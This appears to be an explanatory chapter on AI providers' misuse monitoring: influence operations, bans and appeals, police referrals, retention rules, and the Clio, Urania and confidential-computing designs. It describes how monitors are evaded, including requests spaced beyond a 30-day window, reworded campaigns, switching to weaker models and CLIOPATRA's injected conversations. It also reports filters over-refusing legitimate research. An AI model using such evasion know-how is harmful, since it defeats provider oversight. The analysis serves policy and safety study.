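The group used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). But it mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators create campaign content with its models (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). Much of what OpenAI knew therefore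 came from these reports, whose writers had reason to exaggerate their success. Some of the false claims did spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

The Iranian group pitched articles to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found that about a dozen outlets had published nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. A single request to polish an article or write a pitch would have looked like ordinary journalism.

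OpenAI banned both groups and gave information to the authorities. Antoniuk notes that OpenAI did not identify the people behind the Iranian accounts or attribute the Russian ones to a specific group, although it saw signs of a connection to a successor of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence operations.

Links between operations can remain uncertain even when investigators find shared material. In a case from June 2026, OpenAI found that an account on X had posted the same images as accounts from an earlier Chinese operation. It called this overlap "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection".

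People a provider publicly accuses may also dispute its account. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced a ban on accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel. OpenAI called the institute the core of a Russian influence operation. According to *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the institute replied that other people's use of its name and publications does not prove cooperation. A professor listed as an expert on the institute's website told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she had no connection with the institute. Her statement supports OpenAI's description of the website but doesn't establish who controls the institute.

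The companies chose which of these cases to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse. The reports are good evidence that linking accounts can expose an operation, but readers can infer little about how often it does, because neither company gives a rate of missed cases. Some of the operations had also run for some time. In one, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu over several weeks.

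Exposing an operation does not necessarily end it. *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that OpenAI had written about a year earlier and that had since returned. The operation also made videos with other companies' tools. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a suspected state-sponsored spying campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously, and by September 2026 it had found every class of attacker it investigated doing the same.

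### How enforcement changes the service for everyone

Other people's misuse, or the provider's fear of it, can change the assistant a biologist gets, even if the biologist has never broken a rule. The table lists measures that Anthropic describes.

| Measure | Purpose | Possible effect on an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Broad biology filters on Claude Fable 5 | Limit help with biological weapons | Refusals of legitimate research questions |
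| Identity checks after signs of resale or use from an unsupported country | Find accounts that hide who is using them | Having to prove identity or lose the account |
| Regional blocks | Keep users in unsupported countries off the service | No access, whatever the purpose |
| Summaries instead of Claude's full reasoning | Make copied answers less useful for training | Less information about how Claude reached an answer |
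| Limits on editing earlier parts of a conversation, for new API accounts | Prevent tricks that expose the reasoning | Less freedom in designing an application |

Anthropic introduced the biology filters because it could no longer rule out that its models could help with dangerous research, rather than in response to any one group's misuse.

Regional enforcement is especially imprecise because it applies whether or not the work is harmful. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In two cases involving venoms and toxins, it banned the researchers for using Claude from an unsupported region. Anthropic had designed its biology classifier to allow most of that work because the same research could lead to medicines.

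In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts connected with scams run from the Cambodian town of Poipet and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. If a company blocks registrations by location, honest residents can't sign up either.

Stricter filters can also push determined users to other models. Anthropic says that the Chinese developer Zhipu stopped trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. The bird flu researcher used only Anthropic's weakest models, whose help was mostly clerical. This was a partial success for the filters, but they also kept some honest researchers from getting answers from the stronger models.

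For advanced biology, Anthropic concludes that filters alone can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harm. It favours programmes that give verified users wider access. In such a programme, Ben would get fewer refusals by telling the provider who he is and where he works. These programmes suit a university researcher better than a student or an independent scientist with no institution to vouch for them.

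### Wrongful bans and appeals

A ban can take away a user's saved work, stored memories and a tool their business depends on, while a refusal withholds only one answer. Monitors' false positive rates don't measure how often innocent users get banned, because a company would normally want more evidence than a flag before closing an account.

A provider can read the conversations accurately and still act against the wrong person. Anthropic describes criminals who used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The provider has to disable such a key, even though its owner is a victim of the theft. In another case, an account that looked like one user was a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom drafted a grant application on smallpox-related viruses. Banning the relay cuts off all of its customers.

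Threat reports are a poor guide to how often AI companies ban accounts by mistake, since they describe bans that the companies stand by. Counts of appeals and restored accounts would be much more useful, particularly if they separated individual bans from bans on linked groups of accounts.

Social media gives some idea of what can go wrong when providers enforce rules at scale. In March 2026, Meta said it would give AI a larger role in judging rule violations and appeals. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, describes an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers that lost its accounts over alleged fraud. The owner appealed and lost, with no further review allowed. More than 60,000 users signed a petition asking for human review and an explanation of the bans.

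Meta replied that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also said that older tools had banned the five accounts that journalists asked about. A relative improvement gives little information about how many people are affected. If staff would have wrongly closed 10,000 accounts, 13% fewer mistakes would still mean 8,700 wrongly closed accounts.

An appeal should consider evidence that the first decision lacked, since reviewing the same evidence again is likely to repeat the mistake. Suppose a provider bans all twenty accounts that complained about the clinic, and one belongs to a real patient. An identity check could show that this person is not one of the rival's invented users. It wouldn't show whether the complaint is true, but the provider can restore the account without knowing that.

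Appeals can do little about stricter filters that refuse harmless requests. A user can contest a decision about their own account, but may never learn that a refusal came from a rule the provider wrote after somebody else's misuse. The provider can find these errors only by testing new rules on harmless requests before and after applying them.

### When to tell the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Another 27 people were wounded (Government of British Columbia, 2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account about eight months before the attack without telling the police.

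OpenAI's automated systems flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations several times in June 2025, according to Owen and Hayes in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*. The conversations described several scenarios involving gun violence, and some employees thought they showed an intent to commit real violence, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter*. Decoder.ca's *OpenAI Debated Police Warning in Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some urged the company to notify the authorities.

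OpenAI decided that it had not found "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack, as the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

The ban did not stop the attacker from using ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it discovered a second account only after the attacker's name became public.

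In the letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had revised its criteria over the previous months with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. The new criteria allow for the possibility that a dangerous user never mentions the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI would refer the June account to the police if it discovered the account under these rules. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of the thresholds for automated alerts.

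If OpenAI changed its criteria before the attack, as O'Leary's account suggests, it might have reported the case to the police in time by reviewing recent bans again. A company that relaxes its criteria has good reason to recheck the cases it rejected under the old ones.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, arguing that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Some of the people at OpenAI who had read the conversations feared an attack. A call would have let the police combine this information with whatever else they knew, though nobody can know what they would have done. A ban could not give the police that information, and it did not protect the people of Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

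The privacy argument concerns people who discuss violence with an assistant but will never hurt anyone, including novelists and people who are angry or unwell. If a provider with 500 million users wrongly reported one in 100,000, the police would receive 5,000 reports about harmless people. A police visit can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis, and fear of one may stop others from confiding in an assistant that could have directed them to help. Someone reported by mistake may never find out, and so be unable to appeal.

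Both arguments are compatible with reporting a specific and immediate threat. Cases are harder when reviewers see signs of danger but no definite plan, as in June 2025. OpenAI's newer criteria seem better for these cases, because requiring a target and a date excludes many people who are planning violence but don't describe the plan to a chatbot. The loss of privacy is a reason to have trained people make each decision and to publish how many users the company refers and how many reports prove unfounded. O'Leary promised work on transparency about referrals but gave no figures. Owen and Hayes argue that Canada should bring consumer chatbots under a revised Online Harms Act, which could give lawmakers more say in such choices.

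A court can also make a user's conversations public. OpenAI refused to give British Columbia the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history, according to the attorney general (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California ordered that the logs be released on 8 December, with narrow redactions and without the conversations about weapons and explosives (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*).

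OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law and the US Stored Communications Act, which prohibits the disclosure of users' electronic communications. The judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, and noted that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. The press had already published many of the conversations, and ChatGPT's replies to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems are central to the lawsuits. Courts may therefore be slower to release users' chats that are still private and less important to a case.

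## Monitoring with limited access to conversations

A judge could order OpenAI to release the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations only because OpenAI still had them. Deleting chats sooner would protect users from having them disclosed in lawsuits, stolen or read by curious staff, but it would also destroy the evidence that links one suspicious session to another. Providers have tried compromises ranging from keeping full conversations for months to processing them on machines whose data their staff cannot read.

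### Full logs kept for a limited time

With full logs, a provider can scan every conversation, compare it with earlier ones and have a person read it if something looks wrong. The table gives the retention periods that three companies had published for their consumer products by late 2025.

| | Ordinary chat | Deleted chat | Flagged or reviewed chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes it | Up to 30 days | Longer if security or the law requires it |
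| Claude | Until the user deletes it; up to five years in de-identified form if the user allows training | Up to 30 days | Up to two years, and classifier scores up to seven |
| Gemini | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | About two months for full removal | Up to three years if a human reviewer has read it, even if the user deletes it |

A short retention period limits which patterns a monitor can find. Magnet, the detector that adds up what an account has obtained, flags an account once the account has obtained three of a harm's four components. If a user asks for one component every 20 days, no 30-day period contains more than two requests, so a version of Magnet that deleted everything after 30 days would never flag this user. With a 90-day period, Magnet would flag the user, but the provider would then hold three times as many conversations from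 everybody else.

A provider can also keep the text but restrict who reads it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes these restrictions for business customers' conversations with its most capable models. By default, no employee can read the conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. These controls protect customers from employees who might read conversations out of curiosity, but a court can still demand the text.

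### Legal duties to delete and to preserve

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would normally have deleted, because the output might contain evidence for the case. The order covered the Free, Plus and Pro plans and most API customers. Someone who deleted a chat that June could no longer rely on it being erased within 30 days.

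OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the chats it had already preserved. The court later ordered the company to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. The preservation order did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI did not store their text.

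European law mostly pushes providers to keep less data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them, a rule known as purpose limitation. If a provider keeps Ana's chats for a month to detect abuse, it can't simply use the same copies for advertising. It also may not keep them in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires, so it should be able to justify the period it chooses, whether that is 30 days or two years.

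Ana can ask the provider to erase her data, but the right has exceptions, such as when the provider needs the data for a legal claim. The provider may also be able to refuse while it is investigating a flagged chat. The same rules probably cover a stateful monitor's notes about her account, even if the notes contain none of her words, because they are still information about an identifiable person. The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous data, which gives providers a reason to work with summaries of many conversations instead.

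### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic built Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read the conversations (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024).

Suppose a user asks for a caption for a video about marketing a small business. Clio first extracts features of the conversation, called facets. Ordinary software counts the turns. A small language model identifies the language and, under instructions to leave out private details, writes a sentence about what the user wanted.

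An embedding model then turns each sentence into numbers, and a method called k-means sorts the results into k groups. It assigns each embedding eᵢ to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. This reduces the total squared distance

Σᵢ ‖eᵢ − c(i)‖²,

where c(i) is the centre nearest to eᵢ. The caption request ends up with other requests for social media captions.

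Clio next discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A larger language model reads a sample of the sentences in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details. Another model audits the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private details. Finally, Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a broad group such as digital marketing and work down to a narrower one such as captions.

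Clio cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices. At that rate, a service could analyse ten million conversations a day for about $4,900 a day, so cost is not a serious obstacle.

To measure accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for guessing, and scored above 92% in every language. The researchers had given Clio the list of topics, which made the task easier than discovering them. Accuracy was 84% on a second set of conversations, about 18 harmful topics. The researchers suspect this set was of lower quality, partly because Claude was reluctant to write it.

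In a manual check of 200 real conversations, 96% of the summaries were accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left some topics out.

A model rated how well text from 5,000 real conversations protected privacy, from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, as did about 1.5% of the individual summaries. No group description scored 3 or below. The rating model had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples.

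### Finding coordinated accounts, and missing small groups

Clio has also found coordinated misuse. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. In another, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt structure for sexual role-play. Several such campaigns varied their wording enough to get past software that looks for matching text, but Clio still caught them because it groups conversations by meaning.

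It can also find mistakes in other monitors. Tamkin and colleagues looked for groups that Anthropic's safety classifiers often flagged but that seemed harmless. These included people asking for help with their CVs, and Dungeons & Dragons players whose characters' combat statistics had triggered the classifiers.

Clio passed its published privacy tests in the form that researchers see, but the safety team relies on a version with fewer protections when it bans accounts. For safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum group sizes and the final audit, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts. These staff review suspicious groups by hand, and Anthropic doesn't ban anyone automatically because of a Clio result.

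The twenty letters about the clinic show why the safety team needs the looser version. A minimum size of 50 would remove a group containing only those letters. If the letters were instead part of a group of 2,000 complaints to licensing boards, they would make up 1% of it, and the group's description would probably not mention the clinic.

Clio may not even receive the letters, because it usually works on a random sample. If it takes one conversation in 100, the chance that it gets at least two of the twenty is

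1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹,

or about 1.7%. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, even when it is very harmful.

### When a published summary reveals a user's chat

Publishing Clio's summaries could let information pass from one user to another. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tests whether an outsider could exploit this by adding specially written conversations to the data and reading the resulting summaries.

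The researchers built their own copy of Clio and tested attacks on invented patients' chats, each mixed with 1,000 real public chats. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the illness. When the copy ran on Claude models, the strongest attack succeeded for 39% of patients, compared with 22% for a model that guessed from the known details alone. With Qwen models, the attack succeeded for 81%.

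These attacks become harder as the data grows. With 100,000 chats and an attacker who knew five symptoms, a cautious version of the attack found the illness of only 2% of patients on Claude models, but every answer it gave was correct. Anthropic's own studies have covered a million conversations or more, so the share at risk in them may be smaller. The main tests also left out Clio's final audit, although Annamalai and colleagues found in separate tests that such audits missed major leaks.

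Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. In August 2026, it began a pilot that lets outside researchers study Claude's use through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. In an audit, outside testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider an attacker who adds conversations and then reads the published results. The objection seems fair because the pilot gives more people a reason and an opportunity to try such an attack.

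### Aggregate analysis with differential privacy

Clio's protection depends on language models following instructions to leave out private information. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen et al., 2025) describes a Google system that instead uses differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data, or in this case one conversation, can change the output.

Urania also turns conversations into embeddings and groups them, but it adds random noise when choosing the groups' centres. It then adds noise to each group's size and skips groups whose noisy size falls below a threshold. It samples conversations from each remaining group, and a language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of around 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common keywords. A second model writes the group's description from these keywords alone. Because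 this model is never given a conversation, it cannot leak one even if it fails to follow its instructions.

The three noisy steps each use part of a privacy budget:

ε = ε(centres) + ε(sizes) + ε(keywords).

If each part is 1, the total is 3, so adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e³ (about 20), apart from the small allowance δ. Someone with many conversations gets weaker protection, for the same reason that twenty accounts weakened the limits on training.

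The noise matters most for small groups. If the keyword part of the budget is 1, the noise in each keyword count is typically about 7, because one conversation can affect five counts. Noise of that size barely affects a keyword that appears 2,000 times, but one that appears ten times could easily drop out.

Urania's overall loss of accuracy is harder to determine. Liu and colleagues compare its summaries with those of a simplified Clio, not with known topics, so no figure is directly comparable to Clio's 94%. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) describes how Google used Urania to study requests for image generation without viewing users' images or conversations, and reports that evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to the non-private ones. But a summary can read well and still omit what an investigator needs. For example, the clinic's name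 can't appear in any description unless someone put it on the keyword list.

Urania also never releases the link between a summary and the conversations behind it, because releasing it would break its privacy guarantee. An analyst might learn that fake complaints are becoming more common but couldn't find out which accounts to investigate. Urania therefore works well for studying how people use an assistant but poorly for enforcement.

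### Zero data retention and the most capable models

Under zero data retention, single-session monitors and probes can still check a conversation while the model is answering. The context of a long agent run may contain hundreds of steps, so these checks can cover a good deal of activity.

A monitor that keeps no record of past sessions can't compare them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an OpenAI manager's example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access and what security tools can detect in another. Anthropic mentions attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through, and without a record each looks like a first attempt. The use of stolen login details is also harder to notice if the provider doesn't know how their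 owner normally uses the service.

For these reasons, Anthropic has restricted zero data retention for its strongest models. Since 9 June 2026, it has required business customers to accept 30-day retention to use Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 or their successors. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six such models, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Customers can still use other Claude models without retention. According to Axios, Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and saw a real risk to its business if competitors did not follow.

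OpenAI took the opposite position in August and promised to keep offering zero data retention for its most capable models. Its new system, Private Safety Processing, compares related interactions in storage that the customer controls. If the system finds a problem, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the activity but not its content, and can use that information to decide on enforcement.

Anthropic then announced a similar design in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which says the company worked with more than 100 customers, including large banks whose rules limit who may see certain documents. The design lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of it. Until the system is ready, some customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for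 their own internal work.

OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention for particular models and customers after written notice. Under one alternative, Private Retention, it stores encrypted content that its staff cannot normally review. Under the other, Safety Retention, staff may read content that OpenAI's classifiers have flagged, but OpenAI reserves this for cases of severe risk.

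| Arrangement | Where the content stays | Can software compare sessions? | Who can read flagged content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary zero data retention | Nowhere after the answer | No | Nobody at the provider, except for suspected child abuse images |
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | With Anthropic or the customer's cloud platform | Yes | Approved reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | The customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses | Yes | The customer's staff |
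| Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Storage the customer controls | Yes | The customer's staff |
| Private Retention (OpenAI) | With OpenAI, encrypted | Yes | Nobody at OpenAI unless the law requires it |

The two companies disagree less than they did in the summer. Both now let software compare sessions without showing the text to their own staff. But the conversations remain in the customer's storage, so a court could order the customer to hand them over.

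Sending alerts to the customer works well if the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know that someone has stolen an employee's login, and its staff can best judge whether an unusual request was legitimate. But a company set up to misuse the model has no reason to act on an alert about itself. OpenAI's design handles this case better in theory, because OpenAI also receives a signal and can act on it. Anthropic plans to send alerts from the cross-session analysis directly to the customer, though it continues to run real-time classifiers and its other enforcement systems.

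Campaigns that involve several customers are also harder to find if each customer's content is stored separately. For instance, linking the requests that the virology platform made through several partner companies would require some information to leave each company's storage.

This information could be much less than the full text. Magnet needs only four bits per session for a harm with four components, and a monitor could detect the letters about the clinic by counting requests that concern the same business. But a provider can use such records to answer only questions that somebody thought of in advance. The records also leave little for a reviewer to check. A provider that kept only the count could see that twenty accounts had complained, but not whether their letters described the same visit.

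### Running the monitor on protected hardware

All the designs so far depend partly on trusting a company's promise about what its staff and software will do. Confidential computing replaces some of that trust with hardware protection. The processor protects a program's memory while it runs, so that even the machine's administrators can't normally read it.

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. WhatsApp announced Private Processing in April 2025 to let people have AI summarise their messages without WhatsApp or its owner, Meta, being able to read them. Both rely on a check called remote attestation. The server's hardware computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key built into the chip. The user's device checks the signature and confirms that the fingerprint matches an approved version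 in a public record. The device sends the request only after both checks pass, and encrypts it so that only a server that has passed them can read it.

The signature proves which software is running on which hardware, but not that the software is harmless or free of faults. Outside experts need to inspect the published versions, and users have to trust that the chip has no flaw that would let someone read its memory.

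A misuse monitor could run inside such a system. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, writing for OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, argues that this could support strong safeguards without routine staff access to conversations. A single-session monitor is the easier case because it can read the request on the protected server, allow or refuse it, and keep nothing. Apple and WhatsApp designed their systems not to keep requests after answering, so a cross-session monitor would need an addition, such as encrypted storage that only approved software can open. It could then match the twenty letters without letting anyone at the company read them.

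The monitor still has to report what it finds. If it can report one of eight types of misuse and one of four levels of severity, there are 32 possible alerts, so each alert carries at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information, far too little to reproduce the text of a letter. But a provider that can change the monitor freely could make the same alert mean that a user has mentioned a certain politician. Limiting the size of the alert therefore protects users only if outsiders can also check what triggers it.

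Publishing the monitor's rules lets users check them, but it also shows attackers what to avoid. If the provider keeps the rules secret, the hardware can prove to outsiders only that the approved software is running, not what it looks for. New attacks also require frequent changes to the monitor, and each new version would need the same approval. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incident handling among the unsolved problems.

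Appeals are difficult because nobody at the provider can read the conversation that caused the alert. The user could share it, as OpenAI lets customers do under Private Safety Processing. Sharing would help a novelist whose murder scene caused an alert, but it would help the clinic's real patient much less, because the patient's letter looks like the fake ones.

### The objection to scanning private conversations

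Civil-liberties groups have long objected to software that scans everyone's private communications to find a few offenders. People who know that a system checks what they write may avoid asking about an illness, a crime they suffered or an unpopular political view, even if no person reads it. And once the system exists, a government can demand that it look for something else. Apple faced these objections in 2021, when it proposed checking photos on users' iPhones for known child abuse images before they went to its cloud storage. It dropped the plan the following year and later acknowledged that scanning for one type of content could lead to mass surveillance.

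An AI provider's position is somewhat different, because its model has to process the conversation to answer. The added intrusion comes from judging the conversation for misuse, keeping it, linking it to other conversations and possibly reporting the user. A single-session check that blocks an answer and keeps no record is therefore much easier to defend than a log kept on a person for years.

Anthropic replies that it can protect privacy while finding abuse that no single conversation reveals. Tamkin and colleagues point to strict access controls, Clio's use of summaries instead of full conversations, and its lack of support for analysis by location. They also argue that publishing the system's design is better than building it in secret. They discussed government access to the data with civil-liberties experts.

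These measures protect users from curious employees better than from governments. A company can change an access policy, or a court can override it, as OpenAI's users found in 2025. Storing less data, or only data the company can't decrypt, gives stronger protection because the company has less to hand over.

Better evidence would also strengthen the case for retention. Anthropic says it has seen substantial evidence of attempted misuse, including attacks spread over sessions and accounts, but it does not report how many attacks it caught only because it had kept data for 30 days. If most attacks could have been caught within a week, the remaining three weeks would be hard to justify, but if some took the full month to catch, a shorter period would mean missing attacks like those.

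So far, the new privacy designs are mainly available to businesses. Axios reports that OpenAI built Private Safety Processing for eligible enterprise and API customers, and that the company's zero-retention controls do not cover ChatGPT's consumer plans, even paid ones. A bank can therefore keep its records from OpenAI's staff, while someone who tells ChatGPT about a miscarriage has to rely on the company's access rules. Giving consumers the same protection would be harder because alerts about a misused consumer account would go only to the person misusing it, and banned users can easily open new accounts.
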